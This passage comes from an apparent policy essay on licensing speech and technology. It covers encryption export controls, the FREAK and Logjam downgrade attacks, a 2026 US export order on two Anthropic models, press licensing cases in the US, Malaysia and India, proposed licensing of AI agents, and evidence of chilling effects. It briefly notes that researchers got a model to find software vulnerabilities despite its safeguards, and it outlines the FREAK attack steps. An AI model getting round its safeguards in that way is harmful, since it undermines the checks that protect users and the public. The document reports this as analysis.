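Neither case settled whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. They also left doubt about compiled programs, which computers can run but people can hardly read. The Supreme Court has never ruled on these questions. Someone could rely on Junger's case to publish an AI agent's source code, but it would help them less if they ran the agent to buy hotel rooms, because a purchase is an action rather than an explanation.

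### Counting foreign products

American software companies argued that export licences only sent foreigners to other suppliers for strong encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues looked for those suppliers in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They updated a database that dated back to 1993, posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard.

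Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, a security company that by then owned PGP. These ties gave the authors a reason to search hard for products, but the report names the products it found, so critics could check them.

In 2016 officials in several countries wanted encryption companies to build police access into their products. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated an earlier survey to see whether customers could avoid products with such access. Readers of a popular security blog and newsletter suggested about 600 products, and the researchers found more through Wikipedia, app stores and web searches. Their list has 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States.

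Both surveys missed products, so their totals are minimums. The surveys are strong evidence that a determined foreign buyer could find an alternative to American products, because such a buyer needed only one good product. Hoffman's team had bought or downloaded many of the foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average. Schneier's team reached a similar view in 2016, but relied partly on marketing material, which is weaker evidence.

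A count of these products is a poor guide to how many people use them. The 2016 list counts ArduinoSpritzCipher, free code from Algeria, as one product, and it would count a browser with hundreds of millions of users the same way. In 1996, according to Hoffman and colleagues, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets. An intelligence agency that wants to read ordinary foreigners' messages could benefit greatly from weak default settings, even if all spies and smugglers used stronger encryption.

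The counts also don't show what the licences caused, since nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without the controls. There might have been more, because American companies would have had less reason to hold back, or fewer, because foreign companies would have faced stronger American competition. Schneier and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the 1999 survey showed the controls "did nothing" to reduce availability abroad. The foreign total fell from 805 to 546 after the government relaxed the rules, but Schneier's team attributes this to the internet, which made it easier to get a product from anywhere in the world.

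Individual companies provide better evidence that customers switched. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, supplied it. By 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman's team quotes. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the American companies had lost the chance to sell banks much more than encryption.

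Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold a program that passed a weak browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption. Customers could keep their American browser and replace only the encryption that the licence rules had weakened. Suppliers could also move abroad. Silent Circle, which sells secure communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, stopped work on it that year, groups in France, Germany and Tanzania continued with their own versions.

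### Export-grade keys in 2015

The licences also weakened Americans' security long after the government relaxed them. Companies had written software that could use either strong keys or weak "export-grade" ones. Web servers accepted the weak keys so that foreign browsers could connect, and many operators never turned this option off.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works as follows:

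1. A browser asks a bank's website for normal encryption. An attacker on the same network intercepts the request and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit public key. The keys of this type of encryption are longer than those of ordinary ciphers because attackers can break them by factoring, which is much faster than trying every key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it, but a programming mistake makes it accept.
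4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which by 2015 took several hours and about $100 worth of rented computing. The attacker can then read the traffic and change it.

Censys' *The FREAK Attack* gives the shares of servers that still accepted such keys. Censys is a service that scans the whole internet.

| Servers accepting export-grade keys | 3 March 2015 | Later scan |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
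| All servers offering encrypted web pages | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The first share fell fastest because a few companies were responsible for most of it. According to the blog post *Attack of the week* (2015), the researchers had scanned 14 million sites, so 36.7% is about 5 million. The vast majority of these appeared to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which serve web pages for many other companies. Such a network can fix thousands of sites at once by changing its settings. The share for the most popular domains hardly moved, presumably because many more operators had to act separately.

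Another team announced the Logjam attack two months later. It targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key using a large prime number. Many servers used the same few 512-bit primes for export-grade connections. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime, so an attacker could do it once and then break connections to many servers. *The problem of popular primes* (2016) reports that Logjam's discoverers found 8.4% of the top million websites vulnerable. Email was exposed too. The scans in *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) found 1,045,456 mail servers that used a 512-bit prime for export-grade connections.

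These figures count exposed servers, whether or not anyone attacked them. In March 2015, the online voting site for an election in the Australian state of New South Wales loaded code from an outside server that accepted export-grade keys. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) explains that an attacker could have manipulated that connection. A weakness created by American export rules had therefore put Australian voters at risk.

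Without the licence rules, there would have been little reason to build a deliberately weak option into so many products. The rules were only part of the cause, however. FREAK also relied on a mistake in browsers, and Logjam relied on a flaw in the design of web encryption. Operators could also have removed the weak keys at any time after 2000.

Websites are slow to drop old encryption settings. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) found that roughly a quarter of the sites with the worst grade still accepted export-grade ciphers. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) tested popular sites up to March 2026 for *Mind the Gap*. Among sites run by large providers that already offered encryption designed to resist quantum computers, 18% still accepted versions of web encryption from 1999 or 2006.

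A government could cause the same kind of damage by making companies produce a weaker AI agent for unlicensed customers. Banks and shops would have to accept the weaker version's credentials, and an attacker who could make a strong agent fall back on those credentials would benefit for as long as anyone forgot to disable them.

### Licences to use encryption in France and China

The American rules applied to exporters. A few governments also controlled who could use encryption within their borders. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, found strong domestic controls mainly in countries with little respect for human rights.

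France was an exception among democracies because it restricted the use of encryption. Under a law of 1990, people who wanted to encrypt messages to keep them secret generally needed permission from the prime minister's office, while software that only proved who had sent a message needed a simpler declaration. A law of 1996 made permission easier to get for people who left their keys with an approved third party. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the government would let people use encryption without restriction, because the existing law left French companies and citizens poorly protected. The government soon allowed keys of up to 128 bits without permission, and a law of 2004 removed all restrictions on use. Suppliers still had to declare some products or seek permission to export them.

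China moved in the opposite direction in October 1999. New regulations required official approval to develop, produce or sell commercial encryption products, and prohibited the use of unapproved products. Foreign companies feared that the rules would cover almost every computer and mobile phone, since nearly all contained some encryption. In March 2000 officials explained that the rules covered only products whose core function was encryption, which excluded Windows, browsers and mobile phones.

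China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, narrowed the controls again. Only the state's own systems may protect state secrets, but companies and citizens may use commercial encryption. Its makers can usually choose whether to have it tested, although testing is compulsory for certain products that affect national security or the public interest. Some imports need a licence, but consumer products don't.

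China's licences probably lasted partly because officials stopped trying to cover everyone. After March 2000 they mainly had to supervise companies that made or sold specialised products. A company that ignores the rules can lose its customers, which often include banks and state bodies. The approval process also gives officials technical knowledge of the products and can favour Chinese suppliers. It can serve both purposes even if individuals download foreign programs without permission, so the system's survival is not evidence that it keeps unapproved encryption out of the country.

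Politics also mattered. American companies could lobby Congress, and Bernstein and Junger could challenge the government in court. Foreign companies had enough influence to get the Chinese rules narrowed, but Chinese users had no comparable way to challenge the licence itself. Even so, part of the American system also survives. Large exporters can fit a product review and some reports into their normal business, so they have less reason to fight what remains.

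### Export controls on two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the department let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and that the department reserved the right to require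 a licence again.

The order worked far faster than the rules on PGP because customers used the models on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Unlike with a downloadable model, nobody had a copy to pass on. But customers could still turn to substitutes. The government had acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked the department whether it had checked this.

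The legal basis was also uncertain. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet without receiving a copy was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. As in Bernstein's case, the government relaxed the rule before a court had finally decided whether it was lawful.

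## Official discretion to refuse or withdraw a licence

A power to refuse permission can change people's behaviour even if officials never use it. When the US Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for Anthropic's two models in June 2026, it reserved the right to impose one again. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the department even though it no longer needs a licence.

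How far officials can push people in this way depends on their discretion, meaning their freedom to choose between lawful decisions. A clerk who must register every complete application has almost no discretion, while a minister who may refuse anyone "in the public interest" has a great deal. A prior restraint, the kind of permission rule that Bernstein challenged, lets officials stop words from appearing, whereas a law against libel usually lets a court punish the speaker only afterwards. American judges set detailed limits on such rules in cases about newspaper boxes and a French film.

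### Newspaper boxes in Lakewood

Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, banned private structures on public property and so refused to let a newspaper publisher put coin-operated boxes on its pavements. A federal court found the ban unconstitutional. The city then adopted an ordinance that let the mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper boxes. The mayor had to state reasons for refusing a permit, but could grant one on any terms he considered "necessary and reasonable".

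The publisher challenged the ordinance without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled in the publisher's favour by four votes to three. The majority held, for two reasons, that the publisher did not have to wait for a refusal before suing.

One risk of the mayor's discretion over permits was self-censorship. A newspaper that depends on street sales might endorse the mayor at the next election, or stop criticising him, to get its permit quickly. The mayor would then grant the permit, leaving no refusal for a judge to review. Annual renewal made this worse, because the mayor could guess what a newspaper would print next year from what it had already printed.

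The other reason was that a publisher would struggle to prove that the mayor had abused this power. The mayor could write that a newspaper box was "not in the public interest", and a judge would have no standard for checking that claim. The majority therefore found that neither a duty to give reasons nor a fairly quick appeal could replace written criteria. A small newspaper might also close before it won its appeal.

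Justice White objected in dissent that the majority was stretching a doctrine that the court had developed cautiously over fifty years. The dissenters also thought that if a city could ban the boxes altogether, it could license them under the usual rules. The majority answered with two cases about trucks that carry loudspeakers. In 1948 the court had struck down a rule that let a police chief choose who could use one, but in 1949 it had allowed a city to ban them all. The majority has the better argument, because a total ban also silences the mayor's supporters and so is a poor way to favour them.

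### Deadlines for film censors

Written criteria help little if an appeal takes a year, a problem that an earlier case dealt with. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Baltimore cinema owner Ronald Freedman decided in 1962 to test the law with *Revenge at Daybreak*, an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. He showed it without submitting it. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but a court still convicted him.

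In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for showing a film without a licence. The Court objected to the procedure after a refusal but did not forbid film licensing. The board had no deadline, the cinema had to go to court, and the film stayed banned in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, a judge ruled after four months and the appeal court cleared the film after six months.

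Maryland's highest court had overruled the state's film censorship board in every reported case. Cinemas presumably appealed only their strongest cases, so the board may have been right more often than this record suggests. But one film was rarely worth a lawsuit, especially since distributors could show it elsewhere, as only four states and a few cities actively censored films. So some wrongly banned films probably never reached a judge.

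The court required three safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The cinema does not have to prove that it does.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or ask a court to stop the film. Any ban before the court decides must be as brief as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. Under that procedure, a judge held a hearing within a day of the two sides setting out their dispute and ruled within two days after the hearing. In 1968 the US Supreme Court rejected a local ordinance in Illinois that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court.

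Justice William Douglas agreed with the result in Freedman's case but thought that no film censorship was acceptable, however quick. The safeguards make abuse harder, but a licence can still do harm. A separate opinion in a later US Supreme Court case about Maryland's amended law supported Douglas's view by pointing out that a cinema still had to bear the cost and delay of a dispute.

### Newspaper permits in Malaysia

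Malaysia licenses both presses and newspapers. Under its *Printing Presses and Publications Act 1984*, anyone who uses a press that can print 1,000 impressions an hour needs a licence from the home minister. Many office printers can print that fast (about 17 pages a minute), but the Act exempts documents that ordinary businesses print for themselves. Each newspaper also needs a permit, and publishing without one can lead to three years in prison.

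Permits used to expire, so officials could stop a newspaper by leaving its renewal undecided. The Star's *Suara Keadilan's publication stopped pending Home Ministry decision* (2010) reports that an opposition party's newspaper stopped publishing two days after its permit expired. A committee was dissatisfied with the editor's explanation of an article, and the ministry had not decided whether to renew the permit.

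Malaysia's *Printing Presses and Publications (Amendment) Act 2012* made permits valid until the minister revoked them. It also removed the minister's "absolute discretion" over licences and permits, deleted a clause that kept courts from reviewing the decisions, and gave permit holders a right to be heard before a suspension or revocation. But it added no criteria or deadline for these decisions and no duty to give reasons. The minister also kept "absolute discretion" to ban any publication likely to "alarm public opinion", and the publisher's future publications with it. The Centre for Independent Journalism (2012), which campaigns for press freedom in Malaysia, called the changes "far from adequate".

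The news site Malaysiakini applied in April 2010 to print a daily newspaper, and the ministry refused that August, as Leong recounts in a study of the case. According to Malaysiakini's own report, the minister argued that there were already many newspapers, and that another would reduce their profits and confuse the public. In October 2012 a High Court judge found no evidence of confusion, and ruled that the Act gave no power to regulate the market and that the minister should have given reasons for the refusal.

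The government appealed and lost in October 2013, but the ruling only allowed Malaysiakini to apply again, its lawyer explained in Malay Mail (2013). In March 2014 the minister told parliament that he had refused permits to Malaysiakini and another paper to prevent confusion, according to The Star's *More newspapers create more confusion, says Zahid* (2014). The judge had already rejected that argument. In September 2014, after more than four years and two court wins for the company, the ministry refused again. Malaysiakini's *After two court victories, Mkini still denied permit* (2014) reported that the ministry refused this time because the site "often causes controversy" and could stir up hatred of national leaders.

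Existing permit holders had stronger rights in law. In June 2015 the ministry accused The Edge, a business publisher, of printing undesirable reports about 1MDB, a heavily indebted state investment fund. The Edge had published 300 articles on the fund since 2009 and asked the ministry which ones it meant, but the ministry did not reply. In July the ministry gave the publisher three hours' notice of a half-hour meeting, and the next day ordered a three-month suspension of both of The Edge's newspapers, according to Malay Mail (2015).

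A judge declined to lift the suspension while the case was pending, as The Sun's *The Edge secures leave to challenge suspension* reported. On 21 September she ruled that the ministry had acted illegally and irrationally. By then The Edge had been suspended for eight of the thirteen weeks. The government continued to contest damages until the country's highest court dismissed its appeal in 2017, according to Lawyers for Liberty's *Apex court dismisses govt's appeal against The Edge* (2017).

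The ministry could also use the conditions of a permit against a publication. Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press 2014* (2014) reports that in December 2013 officials indefinitely suspended The Heat, a magazine registered as an economic and social weekly, after it began to cover wider current affairs. Earlier that year, officials had seized copies of two opposition papers for breaking permit conditions, which included selling only to party members.

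Malaysian judges were willing to rule against the government. They even upheld an order quashing a 2008 book ban that the minister had made under "absolute discretion" (Current Law Journal, 2012). In these cases, delays and limited remedies did more damage than any lack of judicial independence. The Act remains in regular use, and the authorities had opened 110 investigations under it in 2026 by 24 June, according to The Star's *110 probe papers opened under Printing Presses Act this year* (2026), though this total does not show how many concerned newspapers.

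### Secret evidence in India

In 2023, India replaced its 1867 law on registering newspapers. Television news channels there also need government permission. The Supreme Court of India (2023) considered the case of Media One, a channel that received security clearance from the home ministry in February 2011 and a ten-year permission that September.

When the government later withdrew its approval, the channel's owner sued. The High Court ruled against the owner twice in early 2022, relying on material that the ministry had shown only to the judges, in a sealed cover. The owner could not answer the accusations because it had not seen them. The Supreme Court decided in the channel's favour in April 2023. Agencies that license AI agents might also claim a need for secrecy, because details of a security flaw can help attackers. They could withhold those details and still tell the agent's owner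 what the agent had done wrong.

### Would licensing agents be a prior restraint?

Suppose the United States required a licence for every AI agent and let an agency refuse or withdraw it. A critic could argue that the law was unconstitutional as follows:

1. People use agents to write and publish, and the Constitution protects what they publish.
2. A licence for a tool that people use to publish restrains publishing itself.
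3. Under this law, nobody could publish with an agent until the agency agreed.
4. The Constitution forbids such a requirement unless written criteria limit the agency's choice and a court can rule quickly.
5. This law provides neither, so it is invalid.

The first premise is strong when a person directs the agent and approves the text, but weaker when an agent publishes something its owner neither asked for nor read.

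Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. The Lakewood ruling supports it, since the majority saw no meaningful difference between handing out newspapers and selling them from a machine. But the majority also required the licence to be closely linked to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with expression. A licence for printing presses easily meets that requirement, but one for AI agents may not, because agents also book hotels, file tax returns and pay bills.

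Defenders of licensing can therefore reply that purchases, filings and transactions are conduct. The Lakewood majority drew a comparison with building permits. An official might refuse one to an unpopular newspaper that wants a new plant, but officials rarely get such a chance, and a court can check how they treat other builders. The majority also distinguished newspapers from soft drinks, because refusing a place for a drinks machine doesn't stop the seller from speaking. An agent's hotel booking consists of words, but it also spends money, which gives the government a reason to regulate it. Filings are harder to classify, because a tax return fulfils a legal duty while a comment on a proposed regulation is political speech, even if an agent submits both through government websites.

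This reply works well for a licence that covers only transactions, but is less convincing for one that covers every agent. A builder who criticises the mayor does not then have to renew the permit for a finished building. But if an agency could withdraw an agent's licence at any time, its officials could look at what the agent had already published, much as Lakewood's mayor could. A court might still decline to strike down such a general law before it is applied, because it is not aimed at publishing. Each publisher would then have to sue after a refusal, as Malaysiakini did.

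### A newsletter and a payment

Suppose Ruth runs an agent that reads her town council's minutes, writes a weekly newsletter and emails it to 3,000 subscribers. In March the newsletter reports that the agency that licenses agents has wasted money. Her licence comes up for renewal in June. If the agency asks for more documents, she may drop the story, even if it never threatens her. Her licence works like a permit to publish a newspaper, and it would be better not to require a licence for writing and publishing. Libel law would still apply to what she publishes.

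Victor's agent pays suppliers from the bank accounts of forty small firms and can send up to $50,000 at a time. If it malfunctions, it could empty an account before anyone notices. A licence could require spending limits, insurance and secure storage of the agent's keys. An inspector can check all three without reading anything the agent has written. In an emergency, the licensing agency could stop the payments for 48 hours while it asked a court for a longer suspension.

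Officials can use even a payment licence to censor. If one of Victor's clients is a newspaper, an official could stop it from paying its printer by withdrawing the licence. Ruth's agent might also pay $20 a month for an email service. If a single licence covered everything the agent does, officials could stop the newsletter by objecting to the payments. A law could avoid this by licensing payments separately. If the agency withdrew that licence, the agent could keep writing and Ruth could pay the bill herself.

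### Clauses that limit abuse

The criteria for a licence should be facts that applicants can check for themselves, such as whether they have $1 million of insurance. A criterion like "fit to operate" would give officials the discretion that Lakewood's mayor had. The grounds for withdrawing a licence should be just as precise, and in Warner's draft bill they are not.

If the agency misses its deadline of, say, ten working days, the applicant should receive the licence automatically. Deadlines this long make sense only for licences held by people or companies. An agent might run for only ten minutes, and even New York's procedure for books would take longer than that.

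The agency's reasons for refusing or withdrawing a licence should identify particular actions in the agent's logs. A provider could not defend a million unspecified transactions, just as The Edge could not defend 300 articles at once. On appeal, a court should be able to pause a suspension and to order the agency to issue the licence. If judges can only send the application back, officials can refuse it again for a new reason.

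A licensing law that lapses unless legislators renew it, as English press licensing did in 1695, limits officials' power. An expiry date on an individual licence can increase that power, because the holder has to satisfy the licensor again. Each agent licence should therefore stay valid until the agency proves a ground for withdrawing it.

The licensing agency should also be separate from the police. Malaysia's Act lets any police officer arrest without a warrant anyone reasonably suspected of an offence under it, including breaking the conditions of a press licence. An agency for AI agents could keep its own records and require the police to get a court order before searching them. Large providers should have no seat on its board and should not fund the firms that inspect their competitors. The law should bar officials from refusing an applicant because the market already has enough providers,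 since existing companies can always argue that it does.

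## Chilling effects on lawful use

A control has what lawyers call a chilling effect when people give up something lawful because the control makes it risky, costly or less private. For example, if Ruth's newsletter depends on a licensed agent, she might drop a true story about the licensing agency even if no official asked her to.

Suppose a country requires everyone who runs an AI agent to register it under their own name and pay $50 a year. A swindler shuts down an agent that was sending out fake invoices, which is the deterrence the law is meant to achieve. A bookshop owner pays the $50 and carries on as before, which is an ordinary cost of compliance. But if a man stops using an agent to read about treatment for alcoholism because he doesn't want a record connecting his name with the subject, that is a chilling effect. It is also a chilling effect if a student abandons a harmless project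 because $50 is too much. The government can fix the student's problem by lowering the fee, but that wouldn't help the man, who objects to the record.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, contrasts two American legal scholars' explanations of why people hold back from lawful activity. Frederick Schauer thought that people mainly fear punishment, because they can't be sure the courts will recognise their innocence. Daniel Solove added other risks, such as an official labelling someone a deviant or a leak exposing what they have read. Clearer laws and fairer courts would reassure people who fear wrongful punishment, but someone who fears a leak would want the government to keep fewer records.

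### Evidence of things that did not happen

A chilling effect is hard to measure because the evidence consists of what people chose not to write or read. Solove pointed out that anyone could establish a chilling effect if courts believed everyone who claimed to have held back, but that firm proof will often be impossible to produce. Schauer admitted in 1978 that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". The US Supreme Court has also been sceptical. In 1972 it refused to hear a challenge to the army's surveillance of civilians from people who could show only a "subjective" chill, and in 2013 it applied the same reasoning to electronic surveillance.

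Surveys are an easy way to study chilling effects. In a 2013 survey that Penney cites, 28% of American writers said that fear of surveillance had made them curtail or avoid some online activities. But such answers are hard to trust, because people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows. Better evidence requires records of what people did before and after a control began, both for those it affected and for a similar group it didn't, but such a group is hard to find when a government watches everybody.

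### Milton's case against licensing

In June 1643 Parliament restored the licensing of books, which had lapsed when it abolished the Star Chamber two years earlier. The poet John Milton attacked the new order in *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet of November 1644 in the form of a speech to Parliament. Much of his case depends on claims about what licensing does in practice:

| Milton's premise | Kind of claim |
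|---|---|
| Readers need to meet bad arguments in order to test good ones | Mostly moral |
| Licensing cannot keep bad ideas out, because people also get them from conversation, songs and foreign books | Empirical |
| Few able people will accept such tedious work, so the licensers will be ignorant or careless | Empirical |
| Scholars who have to satisfy a licenser lose heart, and learning suffers | Empirical |
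| Truth wins when people can argue openly | Empirical, but very hard to test |
| Parliament should not keep a rule that fails in its purpose and damages learning, when courts can punish a harmful book after it appears | Moral and political |

If Milton's arguments are all right, Parliament should have repealed the order. England's later experience supports him on two points. Most of the surviving titles from 1668 had no licence, and the licenser Edmund Bohun complained of the drudgery that Milton had predicted. His claim about truth is the weakest, since a false rumour can do its damage before anybody answers it.

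The premise about scholars describes a chilling effect. Milton travelled in Italy in 1638 and 1639 and visited Galileo, whom the Inquisition was holding under house arrest. Italian scholars complained to him about the state of learning in their country, and he concluded that censorship had "damped the glory of Italian wits". His evidence was hearsay from people with a grievance, but economists have since tested his conclusion.

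### Forbidden books in Catholic Europe

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) uses data on nearly 3,000 published scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. It counts the editions of each scholar's works in modern library catalogues and checks the names against the Church's lists of forbidden books. The median scholar active between 1470 and 1539 had 93 publications. For those active between 1680 and 1749, the median fell to 27, while in Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137 between the same two periods.

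Besides censorship, Italy suffered a fall of about 20% in income per person. To separate the effects of the two, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation of authors learns from the books it can find. In simulations, removing censorship raised the average logarithm of publications per scholar by 43%, while keeping income steady instead raised it by only 12%.

The 43% applies to the natural logarithm of a scholar's publication count, so it is easy to misread. The median scholar has 27 publications, which gives a logarithm of about 3.3. Raising that by 43% gives 4.7, which corresponds to about 111 publications, or about four times as many.

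In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, the Church bans only 18% of unorthodox books, yet the share of unorthodox authors falls from 52% to 29%. Most of the unorthodox books lost this way would therefore have escaped a ban. This shift towards safe subjects accounts for about half of the total effect. The loss is serious, but it can happen without fear of persecution, which the researchers leave out of the main version of the model and add only as a check. In the main version, bans leave the next generation with fewer unorthodox books to learn from, so its own unorthodox books are weaker and printers prefer orthodox ones.

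The main weakness is that the simulation can't be checked against an uncensored Italy, so the estimated size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions. Library catalogues also include reprints from later centuries, which partly reflect later readers' tastes.

*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) uses a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index of forbidden books, it compares listed authors with unlisted ones, before and after the index appeared, in cities within 500 kilometres. Before the Paris index of 1544, a listed author had a 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards, that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to unlisted authors, a drop of about two-thirds.

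Comparing authors the Church had listed with authors it had not gives good evidence that the ban worked against its targets. But a chilling effect would show up among the unlisted authors, who are the comparison group. The comparison understates the harm if printers became nervous about unlisted authors too, and exaggerates the fall in printing of listed authors if printers used their idle presses for unlisted ones.

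Printing firms' records offer limited evidence on whether bans also discouraged lawful printing. After the indexes of Venice, Rome and Antwerp, firms that had printed the newly forbidden authors produced fewer editions, but the drop was mainly in works by listed authors. These firms don't seem to have become much more cautious about printing other authors. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, similarly compared Venetian printers who had specialised in transgressive books with those who hadn't. Blasutto and de la Croix report that this study also found a causal effect on the number of publications.

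The Spanish index of 1551 had almost no measurable effect. Becker and colleagues think this is because the Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1478, was already prosecuting authors and printers. Spanish presses had rarely printed works by leading Protestants, so the index had little left to suppress. A researcher who looked only at what changed after 1551 might wrongly conclude that Spanish censorship was harmless.

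Cities that printed forbidden authors also attracted more famous people. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) conclude that censorship may quell dissent but comes "at the cost of losing creative minds". But these cities may already have been livelier or more tolerant, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of authors.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013 newspapers published secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism, even though reading them was lawful.

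Penney chose 48 English articles that matched a list of terrorism keywords from the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". They had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the earlier and later months and measured the gap between them in June 2013. This gave an immediate drop of over 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during two wars in Gaza.

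Penney then narrowed the group to the 30 articles that seemed most sensitive, based on a survey of 415 internet users, and compared them with others:

| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles on terrorism | −26% |
| Domestic security agencies | −19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | −2%, not statistically significant |
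| All English articles | −15% |

Traffic across the whole site fell by 15%, which leaves about 11 percentage points of the drop for terrorism articles that might be due to fear. An earlier study of Google found a 5% drop in searches for sensitive terms. The result is less clear because traffic to articles on security agencies fell almost as much as traffic to those on terrorism. After a correction for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next, the gap widened, with drops of 25% for terrorism and 7% for security agencies.

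The strongest criticism came out of a lawsuit against the NSA by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, which used Penney as an expert witness. The government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. According to *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak. Salzberg also objected that views of the comparison articles had followed a different trend before June, and he found no long-term decline in data up to 2018.

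Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, called Salzberg's analysis flawed. They disagreed partly over whether to add the 48 articles together, as Penney did, or to look at each separately, which Penney thought would obscure the pattern with noise. Adding them together doesn't resolve the objection about timing, since Salzberg also found the April peak in the totals. Some readers probably did stay away in the summer of 2013, but the size of the effect is uncertain and there is little evidence that it was permanent.

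### A paper withdrawn in Pittsburgh

Occasionally there is a record of what someone gave up. In September 2000 a group of music and electronics companies invited the public to try to remove hidden watermarks from digital music. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported defeating all four watermarks. The team waived any claim to the prize money, which would have required secrecy, and planned to present a paper at a conference in Pittsburgh in April 2001.

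A lawyer for the recording industry then told Felten in a letter that publishing could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This 1998 law prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools to do so. It was unclear whether a scientific paper could count as such a tool. The team withdrew the paper and in June asked a federal court to declare publication lawful. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue. Felten's team presented the paper that August, and the judge dismissed the case in November.

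The delay was only about four months, but Felten had a well-known university and a team of lawyers behind him. That same August, Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a flaw in a system for protecting digital video and would not publish it for fear of the same law. In 2005 Felten and a student, J. Alex Halderman, found that copy protection on Sony BMG's music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. While people kept playing the discs, the two spent weeks consulting lawyers before they published.

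The Act has always had exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but their conditions are narrow. It lets the Librarian of Congress grant further exemptions every three years. One in 2006 covered the kind of CD that Halderman had studied. In 2015, fourteen years after the letter to Felten, the Librarian granted a much broader exemption for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, then widened it in 2018. That exemption still doesn't cover supplying tools to others. In 2024 the Librarian refused a separate exemption for people who test generative AI models for bias and other harmful output, partly because the obstacles came more from companies' terms of use than from the Act.

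A law on agent identifiers could create the same problem for anyone who tests whether they can forge an identifier or remove it from an agent. Legislators could avoid this by protecting such tests from the start.

### Leaflets without names

A duty to give a name can silence people, as the US Supreme Court has twice found. Milton opposed licensing but accepted a duty to register the printer's name, and preferably the author's, though his own pamphlet carried only his name and not the printer's. Such a duty seems fair because anyone may publish and the courts know whom to punish.

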